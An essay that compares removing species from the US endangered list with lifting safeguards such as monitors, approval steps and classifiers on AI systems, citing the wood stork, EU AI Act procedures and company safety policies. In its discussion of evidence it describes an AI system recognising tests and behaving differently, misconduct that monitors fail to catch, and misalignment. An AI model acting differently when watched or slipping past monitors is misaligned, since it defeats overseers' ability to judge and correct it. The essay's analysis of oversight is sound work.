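# Deciding When an AI System Needs Less Oversight: Lessons from Removing Species from the Endangered List

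## What delisting is, and what less oversight would mean for an AI system

Delisting a species means removing it from a government's list of endangered and threatened species, which ends the legal protection that listing provides. In the United States, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 governs both listing and delisting. Officials have delisted the bald eagle, the brown pelican and dozens of other animals and plants under the act.

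People who build or use AI systems face a similar decision. They put safeguards, meaning any measures that limit or monitor it, on a capable system. After the system behaves well for months, somebody asks whether one of the safeguards can be removed. Existing rules for AI deal mostly with adding safeguards, whereas conservation officials have had to make removal decisions, and defend them in public, for fifty years. No published work appears to compare the two, so applying any lesson from species to AI systems is an inference that needs its own justification.

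### The Act, from listing to relisting

The Act has two grades of protection. An endangered species is at risk of dying out across its whole range, meaning the area where it lives, or across a significant part of it. A threatened species is likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. To put a species in either grade, officials must find that it belongs there because of at least one of five factors, which appear in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 4. Determination of Endangered Species and Threatened Species*. In plain words, they are:

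- (A) present or threatened destruction or curtailment of the species' habitat or range
- (B) overuse, whether for trade, recreation, science or education
- (C) disease or predation
- (D) gaps in existing regulation, meaning the other laws and programmes that might protect the species
- (E) any other natural or human cause that bears on the species' survival

Officials may consider only the best scientific and commercial data available. But in *Endangered Species Act*, a lecture for the Environmental Law Institute's summer school, Li (2026) describes listing as a policy decision as well as a scientific one, because someone has to choose how far ahead the "foreseeable future" extends and how probable something must be to count as "likely".

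Listing often begins with a petition, which any interested person may file. The Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency responsible for most listed species, should decide within 90 days whether the petition deserves a full review and within twelve months whether listing is warranted. A proposed rule, a period of public comment and a final rule follow. The wait can be far longer. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that often sues the Service, reported in *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026) that the six species had waited 14 to 19 years for a proposal.

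Once a species is listed as endangered, nobody may kill, trap, harass or trade in it without a permit, and federal agencies must consult the Service before they fund or approve anything that could jeopardise a listed species. A developer whose site overlaps with a listed species' habitat often faces years of permitting, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026). Under a July 2026 rule, newly listed threatened species no longer automatically get the same level of protection as endangered ones, the National Law Review reported, and the Service will write separate rules for each.

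Once a species is on the list, the Service must normally write a recovery plan. The plan contains actions for particular sites, estimates of time and cost, and recovery criteria, which are measurable conditions for moving the species down to the threatened grade (downlisting) or off the list. Many plans are old. Li reproduces figures from Malcom and Li, who found a median age of 20.5 years in 2018.

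Officials must also review each listed species at least once every five years. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Five-Year Status Reviews* gives four possible recommendations: move the species to a higher level of protection, move it to a lower one, delist it or keep its status the same. Changing the status requires a separate rule, which the Service writes as its priorities and resources allow. Of the 1,484 completed reviews that Li tallies, 94 percent ended in no change and about 3 percent in a recommendation to delist. Slow recovery probably explains most of the no-change results.

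To delist a species, officials go through the five factors again. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Delisting a Species* (1998) sets out the order: the species reaches its recovery goals, officials assess the remaining threats, the Service publishes a proposed rule, independent specialists and the public comment on it, and the Service either issues a final rule or keeps the species on the list. Factor D matters more at this stage than at listing, because officials now have to consider which protections will remain once the Act's own are gone.

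A species can be delisted because it has recovered, because it has gone extinct, or because new information shows that the listing was mistaken or out of date. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Delisted Species* lists at least eight birds, including Bachman's warbler, that the Service removed as extinct on a single day in November 2023. A proposal in the Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing Endangered and Threatened Species* (2025) would drop the reference to recovery from the first ground, so that the only test is whether the species meets the definition of endangered or threatened.

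After a delisting for recovery, the Service and the states must monitor the species for at least five years. If the species does poorly, the Service can extend the monitoring or relist it through the ordinary procedure. The Service can also issue an emergency rule, which may take effect on publication but lapses after 240 days unless officials finish the ordinary procedure by then. Relisting is very rare, and National Geographic reported in 2019 that it had never happened. Courts have also restored protection by striking down delisting rules for wolves and grizzly bears.

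Li reports 2,386 listed species in mid-2026, of which 1,680 live in the United States. There have been 138 delistings since the Act began, 84 of them for recovery.

### The wood stork

The wood stork, a wading bird of the south-eastern coastal plains, has been through every stage except relisting. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service listed the US breeding population as endangered in 1984, after it had fallen by more than 75 percent since the 1930s. The Service downlisted it in 2014 and proposed delisting in February 2023. The final rule, *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2026), took effect on 12 March 2026. By then the number of breeding colonies had grown from 27 to about 100. In its press release, the Service estimated that there were 10,000 to 14,000 nesting pairs, more than twice the number at listing.

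Several members of the public objected that the stork had not met all its recovery criteria, and they were right. The plan called for an average of more than 1.5 chicks per nest per year in each of four breeding regions. Southern Florida, the historical core of the population, averaged 0.8 in the five years to 2022. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service described this as "slightly below the target", although it was only about half the target. Its better argument was that storks had moved north since the plan was published in 1997. More than 5,000 pairs a year now nest around the coastal marshes of Georgia and the Carolinas, so the species depends less on southern Florida than it did. The Service could make this argument because recovery criteria guide the decision without binding it, a reading of the Act that a federal appeals court upheld in 2012.

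Another objection concerned factor D. SELC (2026), the Southern Environmental Law Center, pointed out that after the Service proposed the delisting, the Supreme Court's decision in *Sackett v. EPA* cut back federal protection of wetlands. The Service accepted that some of the stork's wetlands had lost protection but judged the remaining laws adequate. It also said that delisting does not mean that no threats remain. A residual threat is a danger that has been reduced enough to permit delisting but is still present. The possible future threats on the Service's watch list include the Asian swamp eel, an invasive species in Florida that depletes the small fish that storks eat.

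The Service will monitor the stork for ten years, twice the legal minimum. Storks first breed at about four years old, and habitat loss may take time to appear in the nest counts. The stork is no longer the latest species to leave the list. Stevenson (2026), in *Once imperiled wetland plant leaves endangered species list*, reported the delisting of the northeastern bulrush in June.

### What surrounds an AI system

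*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control of an AI system from oversight of it. Control operates before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight works through policy or later review to detect, repair or discourage failures. Most discussions don't separate the two, and the word "safeguard" covers both. Four kinds of safeguard matter for the comparison.

Testing before release includes ordinary trials and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It takes skilled labour and computing, and it delays the release. Since a new version may behave differently from the last, developers have to repeat much of the testing for each one.

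Monitoring means that people or programs read the record of what the system does and raise an alarm at anything odd. Running the monitor and checking false alarms costs money, and users give up some privacy. As Manheim and Homewood note, an audit of past errors is effective only if it can identify what happened.

Under human approval, a person must agree before the system acts. This probably slows the system more per action than any other safeguard, because the system can go no faster than the person. Manheim and Homewood note that speed or economics can rule it out. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions already made provides only "a veneer of human oversight". An operator who drops that kind of approval step may lose very little safety, and it helps to know this before debating whether the system has earned less oversight.

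Access limits keep the system from reaching things such as passwords, payment accounts or the open internet, or restrict who may use it. They take few resources to run, but they prevent the system from doing some work it could otherwise have done. Limits fixed in advance suit narrow machinery such as fuel injector pumps, where engineers can describe every relevant situation, much better than they suit a general-purpose system.

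Apart from the remark about speed and economics, these drawbacks are inferences from how each safeguard works, not measurements. They suggest that "less oversight" is too vague to decide on. A usable decision would be a clearance, meaning permission for a specific AI system to run with a specific safeguard reduced or removed. For example, a clearance might let a particular version of a coding assistant edit files in test projects without asking, while a monitor still reads its logs.

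Clearing a system would require evidence that it is reliably aligned, meaning that it consistently does what its developers and users intend. Nobody can observe this directly, just as no biologist can directly observe that a species has recovered, so people would have to infer it from the system's conduct. A reliably aligned system would rarely break its instructions across many varied tasks, including tasks where breaking them would bring a better score. It would also report its own mistakes and behave the same whether or not it had any sign that someone was watching.

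Even the simplest of these measures, the rate of misconduct, can mislead. If reviewers find *m* cases in *n* actions, and they catch a share *d* of all misconduct, the natural estimate of the true rate is *m*/(*dn*). For example, if they find 10 cases in 100,000 actions and catch half of all misconduct, the estimate is about 20 cases in total. But when *m* is zero, the estimate is zero for any *d* above zero, so a monitor that misses almost all misconduct can produce the same clean record as one that catches almost all of it.

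### Where the comparison holds

The main difference is that the Act protects a species from people, while oversight protects people from the AI system. The table lists the remaining parallels and the weak point of each.

| Conservation | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Listed species | AI system running under safeguards | A developer can replace a system overnight; a species changes over generations |
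| Threat, under the five factors | Cause of misconduct, such as faulty training or a user's manipulation | Most threats come from outside the species; many causes of misconduct lie inside the system |
| Population count | Behaviour record: logged actions and the misconduct found in them | Storks do not nest differently for the surveyors; an AI system may recognise a test and act differently in it |
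| Relisting | Restored safeguard | Relisting takes a legal rule; an operator may need only minutes |

Officials delist a stork when they conclude that its surroundings are safe enough for it, but anyone who clears an AI system has to conclude that the system does not pose too great a risk to others. Ten thousand nesting pairs spread over six states help the species survive a bad season in one of them, whereas ten thousand copies of an AI system share the same faults, and each extra copy adds to the harm a fault could do.

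Other features of the problem do carry over. The first is that protection is expensive, which is why people need a procedure for removing it. Landowners and developers have agreed to more than 1,200 habitat conservation plans, covering over 46 million acres by Li's count, to get permits for activities that the Act would otherwise forbid. Companies that pay people to approve an AI system's actions have a similar reason to ask whether they still have to. In both cases, the people who save money when protection ends are often not the ones who suffer if it ends too soon.

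The evidence is also weak in a similar way for species and AI systems. The pandemic prevented a full survey of stork colonies in 2020, so the later five-year averages rest on incomplete data. A deeper problem is that every count in the delisting rule comes from years when the Act was in force. The counts show that storks did well under protection, but officials had to infer from habitat, threats and other laws that they would do well without it. Some species, called conservation-reliant, meet their recovery targets only while people keep managing them, and their numbers alone may look just like those of fully recovered species. A clean record from an AI system whose every action needed approval has the same defect, because it reflects both the system's behavior and its approvers' decisions.

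Finally, removing protection too early can do more harm than removing it too late. When a recovered species stays on the list, developers keep applying for unnecessary permits and staff have less time for species still waiting. But a species delisted too early may collapse, and extinction is permanent. Similarly, an unnecessary approval step slows each of an AI system's actions slightly, while an operator who drops a necessary step may discover the mistake through a harm that restoring the step cannot undo. This is a strong reason to require more evidence for removing a safeguard than for keeping it. It is a weaker reason to keep every safeguard indefinitely, because reviewers who must approve thousands of harmless actions have less attention left for a dangerous one.

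## What AI laws and company policies say about lifting safeguards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two procedures that resemble delisting a species. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can remove a kind of use from the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a company can ask the Commission to reconsider its judgement that a model is dangerous. Most other rules on lifting safeguards appear in policies that AI companies write for themselves and can change.

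### Leaving the European Union's lists

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 7, the Commission may remove a use from the list if the systems concerned no longer pose "any significant risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the removal does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

The Commission judges the risk by the same eleven criteria it applies when adding a use. They include how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override them, what harm they have already caused and how easily people can reverse a bad outcome. Another criterion, the protection other EU laws provide, is similar to factor D in the Endangered Species Act.

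The Commission faces different thresholds for adding and removing a use. It must find that a use is at least as risky as those already listed before adding it, but must find that no significant risk remains before removing it. A use might therefore become safer than everything else on the list and still have to stay there, although the Commission could not add it today. American officials apply the same definitions of "endangered" and "threatened" whether they are adding a species to their list or removing one.

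The condition about overall protection is harder to interpret. Read literally, it would allow a removal only if the deleted requirements achieved nothing or another law had the same effect, since deleting any other requirement lowers protection. Nobody has had to settle the point, because Article 7 applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest. A removal would also cover a whole kind of use, so a single recruitment system could not be taken off the list because of its excellent record.

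The European Commission's text of *Article 52* covers individual general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and in particular those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after at least six months, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but need not carry out the reassessment. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

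This right covers only models that the Commission itself designated. Other models enter the category when their providers notify the Commission that the models have met the Act's threshold for high-impact capabilities. Providers may argue in that notification that their model is an exception, but they carry the burden of proof. Article 52 gives them no later opportunity to make this argument.

American officials review listed species on a fixed schedule, but in the European procedure the company that would benefit from the change has to request it. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders could probably see that a model had been removed. But Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the request or its reasons, whereas the Fish and Wildlife Service had to answer objections to the wood stork's delisting in the final rule.

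The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for providers of general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a test under which some new models receive less scrutiny. A developer may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a reference model that has already been fully assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risks, score no higher on quick capability tests and have no known design difference that would make it more dangerous. The developer then does not need outside evaluators for the risk in question. Because a model qualifies mainly by being no more capable than the reference model, the test would be of little use to a developer whose new model was more capable and also better behaved.

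In July 2026 the European Union also eased the Act by amending it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In the preamble, legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software meant only for convenience or efficiency. Legislators thought the old definition could cover systems whose risks did not justify it, so this change resembles delisting a species because its original listing was a mistake. Neither change relied on evidence that any AI system had behaved well. The regulation also tightened the Act by banning certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

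### What company policies allow

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

The policy's main rule about reducing safeguards covers those described in Risk Reports, the public assessments that Anthropic issues every three to six months. Anthropic must either keep to these descriptions or report any noteworthy change, generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The rule for protections against chemical and biological weapons is firmer. Anthropic may change their details but undertakes to keep them at least as strong. Its staff could therefore replace a filter with a better one, but a model's good record would not permit them to drop the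 filters.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the risk anyway. The public usually learns of a changed safeguard after the change, whereas under the Endangered Species Act the proposal and public comments come before it.

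Anthropic relaxes one safeguard for trusted users, who can get exemptions from its classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In its 2024 plans for these exemptions, Anthropic described vetting a partner as a "compensating control" that makes up for the weaker filter. The exemptions depend on trust in the user, though, and these users get the same model as everyone else.

Anthropic has also loosened the policy itself several times. The table gives four examples from its changelog.

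| Version | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less capable models no longer need protection against distillation, which means training another model on their outputs | These models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities |
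| 2.2, May 2025 | The main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The weapons threat came mostly from large numbers of users, and few employees could steal a model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the contents are too sensitive to share so widely |

Some of these reasons seem sound. The second resembles a finding that a species was never in danger. But none of them is based on a model's record of good behavior.

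OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework explicitly allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

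Anthropic's policy contains a similar idea. The company promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A serious argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves less when others release the same capability without restraint. But a competitor's release is not evidence that the first company's system has become more trustworthy.

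Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, comes closer to a general test. Once a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, the company may release it to the public only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In principle, staff could justify removing a safeguard the same way, by showing that the argument still holds without it. This is an inference, and the framework does not set out a procedure for doing so.

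The clearest promise to reward good conduct appears in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, its AI model, in January 2026. In it, the company says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. But the constitution has no measurable criteria like those for delisting in a species recovery plan. It does not specify how much trust a particular permission requires or who would confirm that Claude had earned it.

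### The rewrite of February 2026

Officials delist a species when they find, under a standing rule, that it no longer needs protection. Congress could also end the protection by amending the Endangered Species Act, even if the species were no better off than before. Safeguards on an AI system could be lifted in either way, but only a finding under a standing rule provides any evidence about the system.

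Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy with Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

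Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

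Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also worried that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts".

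In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz also saw flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, and so paid less attention than usual to its exact wording.

Anthropic may be right that the old promise had become unworkable, and Mowshowitz may still be right that people should not have had to discover this after relying on it. But none of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that its models had proved safe. Its tests had become ambiguous, so it could no longer show that one of the risks was low. Whatever its merits as policy, the rewrite therefore sets no precedent for lifting safeguards because a model has earned trust.

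In the rewrite, Anthropic mainly gave up a promise about future safeguards. It planned to keep or improve the stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had already activated in May 2025.

The comparison with conservation law shows why critics found the change unsettling. The Fish and Wildlife Service may depart from a recovery plan, as it did for the wood stork, but it cannot repeal the five factors, and a court can strike down its decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but it can change the conditions it set for itself without any outsider's consent.

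### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Risk Reports were part of the same rewrite. In each one, Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also list noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report. If Anthropic wanted to reduce a safeguard because of a model's good record, it would probably give its reasoning in a Risk Report.

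Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to an argument from good conduct. Anthropic argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that it would very likely have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The limitations it lists include that a model's tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. Either would weaken an argument from past conduct.

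Even if the argument is correct, it would not justify removing the monitors. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment. The overall risk rating assumes that those safeguards are running, much as the stork counts came from years when the Act was in force. Someone who wanted to drop a safeguard would have to make the case again without it.

According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low in August.

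Constantin mainly discusses a safeguard that Anthropic removed by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages, so nobody could find the gap in the usual logs.

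Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. This is somewhat reassuring, though how reassuring depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, as its policy requires. But its first Risk Report had come out in February, while the filters were still off. A company that must report changes in its safeguards can report only the changes it has noticed, so it would also need to check regularly that each safeguard it has described is running.

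Outside reviewers could help with this. Under the policy, Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see an almost complete report and publish their comments, but they cannot block a decision.

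METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and question framing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

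One way to cross that threshold is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR used the private version of the August report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. This seems to leave open whether outside review is now compulsory, because the policy's definition of "highly capable" applies to individual models.

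These reviews are valuable even without a veto. METR had access to data that the public did not, and it disagreed with Anthropic in print, although Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this had been a mistake, because Anthropic was revealing much that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic's chief executive reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator inside the company would probably have a better chance of noticing a disabled filter than someone who reads a report twice a year.

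### Models withdrawn and returned

The US government has already lifted a restriction on particular AI models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

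Accounts of the withdrawal describe the reasons only in general terms. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported "potential security concerns". It also quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approval. Axios's newsletter *AI+ Government* described a pattern of interventions in individual companies "without clear rules".

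An executive order signed earlier in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. One commentator had predicted that this would amount to compulsory licensing, and argued in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the treatment of Fable 5 had proved the prediction right. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

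The models were unavailable for nineteen days, which shows that a government can restrict an AI system and lift the restriction far faster than it can list and delist a species. To learn more from the episode, outsiders would need to know what had changed by 1 July. Anthropic might have fixed a fault or added a safeguard, or officials might have decided that they had overestimated the danger. Only a fix to the models themselves would suggest that they had become safer under the same safeguards. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether restoring access was a good decision. The Endangered Species Act, by contrast, requires a published rule even for an emergency listing.

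Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's essay also proposes five principles for legislation, all of which would add restraints: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. At some point Anthropic will have to decide that its safety measures have caught up, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no test for ending a voluntary pause of this kind.

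## Criteria: what must be shown before protection is lifted

A test for ending a restriction is most useful when written before the decision comes up. Since 1988, Congress has required every recovery plan for an endangered species to contain, as far as practicable, "objective, measurable criteria" for taking the species off the list. A Senate report from the time criticized most earlier plans for lacking criteria to judge their success.

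Congress did not define the phrase. Himes Boor (2014), in *A Framework for Developing Objective and Measurable Recovery Criteria*, compared how scientists, courts and other statutes had used it, and proposed six minimum standards. A criterion should have:

- a numerical threshold, in units that someone can calculate
- a period over which the species must meet it
- a stated area or population to which it applies
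- a sampling procedure, including the sample size
- a level of statistical significance
- scientific evidence that a species meeting it has a low enough risk of extinction

The National Marine Fisheries Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which share the work of the Endangered Species Act, ask for less. Under the Fisheries Service's *Interim Endangered and Threatened Species Recovery Planning Guidance* (2004), a criterion can be measurable without containing a number. One example is a state management plan that the agency agrees will work after delisting, though the agency concedes that this is somewhat subjective.

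The guidance reprints the criteria for the piping plover, a small shorebird of the Atlantic coast, as a model of good population criteria. The plover's 1995 plan requires 2,000 breeding pairs, maintained for five years, with a minimum number in each of four regions. It also requires a five-year average of 1.5 fledged chicks per pair, measured at sites that hold at least 90 percent of the birds. These criteria specify a threshold, a period, an area and part of a sampling procedure, but no significance level. The figure of 2,000 was also tentative, since another criterion requires scientists to verify that this many pairs would preserve the bird's genetic diversity. Himes Boor's last standard is the hardest to meet, because showing that a number is enough is much harder than choosing one.

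### Counting animals and examining threats

Some recovery criteria, like the plover's, are based on population size, while others require evidence that a particular threat has shrunk. In 1995 a federal court ruled in *Fund for Animals v. Babbitt* that recovery criteria must address each of the five factors, since officials have to consider all five before delisting a species. The National Marine Fisheries Service therefore tells the writers of its recovery plans to set criteria under each factor that applies and to list population criteria separately.

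Under the guidance, a healthy count is not enough to delist a species. Captive breeding can raise the species' numbers while the original threat continues, and the numbers will fall again once releases of captive-bred animals stop. In other cases, listing may have ended the hunting that caused the decline, and hunting could resume after delisting unless another law prevents it.

The Gila trout, a fish of Arizona and New Mexico, shows how quickly a good count can become out of date. In 1987 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to downlist the trout because it had met the criteria in its recovery plan. After severe fire, flooding and drought, three of the five remaining populations declined sharply, and the Service withdrew the proposal. The count had been accurate, but the criteria had not required enough populations, in enough separate places, for the species to survive a series of disasters.

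Threat criteria have their own weaknesses. For *Recommendations for Improving Recovery Criteria under the US Endangered Species Act*, Doak, Himes Boor and colleagues (2015) held a workshop with agency staff and conservation groups and collected examples from real plans. The paper offers expert judgement and does not statistically compare the outcomes of different plans. The table gives five of its examples, each with an assessment that is partly inferred.

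| Species | What its plan requires | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Short-tailed albatross | A set population size, growth rate and distribution | Easy to check, but covers no threats directly |
| Vermilion darter, a small fish | Specific limits on cloudy water for ten consecutive years | Precise, but clear water may still hold few darters |
| Sei whale | Continued investigation of each threat, with effective action where necessary | Too vague for anyone to know when the whale has met it |
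| Smalltooth sawfish | Public education programmes, among other things | Officials could run the programmes while the sawfish declined |
| Island fox | A low calculated risk of near-extinction, sustained for a set number of years | States the accepted risk and allows for new data |

The sawfish criterion confuses what managers do with how the species is faring, which is a common mistake. Agency staff and conservation groups told Doak and colleagues that plan writers sometimes list an action as a criterion to emphasise it, or because it may then be easier to fund. About half of all plans have only one or a few writers, so there may be nobody to object.

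A more serious fault is that many plans never explain why a species that met the criteria would be safe. Gerber and Hatch criticised plans for this in 2002, and Doak and colleagues found the same fault in recent ones. They recommend population viability analysis, a family of models that estimate how likely a population is to fall below a chosen level within a chosen time. Planners would first state the risk they accept, such as a 5 percent chance of extinction within 100 years. They would then work out the population size and the reduction in each threat needed to keep the risk below that level. The current Gila trout criteria come close to this. They are based on the numbers of populations and occupied streams, because an analysis showed that these figures best indicate whether the trout can survive catastrophic fires.

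The National Marine Fisheries Service's guidance, however, allows such models only as a supplement to threat criteria, because every model contains assumptions about the threats and their effects. Doak and colleagues reply that conventional criteria depend on the same assumptions without stating them. They seem to be right, and an assumption is easier to correct when it is written into a model. But a model cannot include a threat that its builders never considered, and going through the five factors one by one at least makes them look for such threats. There is therefore a good case for using both models and threat criteria.

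Doak and colleagues accept that their approach would keep some species on the list for longer. They do not regard this as a valid objection, since officials should not delist a species unless they can say with reasonable certainty that it has recovered. They also stress that science cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

### The Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, has used numerical criteria since 1994 to rank species by extinction risk on its Red List. The list gives species no legal protection by itself, but many governments draw on it when deciding what to protect. By 2025, assessors had ranked 172,620 species and judged 48,646 threatened.

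A species moves to a higher threat category on the Red List as soon as it meets any one of that category's criteria, but it moves to a lower category only after five years of meeting none of the criteria for the higher one. This delay prevents a species from being moved down because of one or two good seasons. If the original assessment was a mistake, assessors may correct it immediately.

One criterion considers both the size of a population decline and its causes. A species normally qualifies as endangered if its numbers have fallen by at least 50 percent over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The threshold rises to 70 percent if the causes are clearly reversible, understood and over, so a species can decline further without being classified as endangered under this criterion.

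In their 2026 review *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues defend considering threats and symptoms together. They argue that it is often easier to establish that a species is in trouble than to establish why, and that the same symptom, such as a shrinking population, can be far more dangerous for one species than for another. They conclude that most recent criticism of the Red List concerns individual assessments or rests on misconceptions, and that no proposal for a major change has met the conditions such a change should satisfy. Many of them help run the list, so their overall verdict is less surprising than some of their particular arguments.

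The criteria are hard to test because ranking a species as threatened may prompt the conservation work that saves it, so its survival does not show that the ranking was wrong. Researchers have therefore used cases that the list could not have influenced. Keith and colleagues took pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, and gave assessors only data from before the extinction. The assessors put the extinct species in the high-threat categories and the survivors in the low ones, although individual assessors often interpreted the same evidence differently. Other researchers simulated populations and found that the criteria identified the doomed ones long before they died out.

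People who write criteria for AI systems will have the same difficulty, because a clean record under a safeguard cannot show whether the safeguard was necessary. By analogy with the extinct species, they could partly address this by applying the criteria to systems with known faults, including some that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. If many of those systems met the criteria, the criteria would be too weak.

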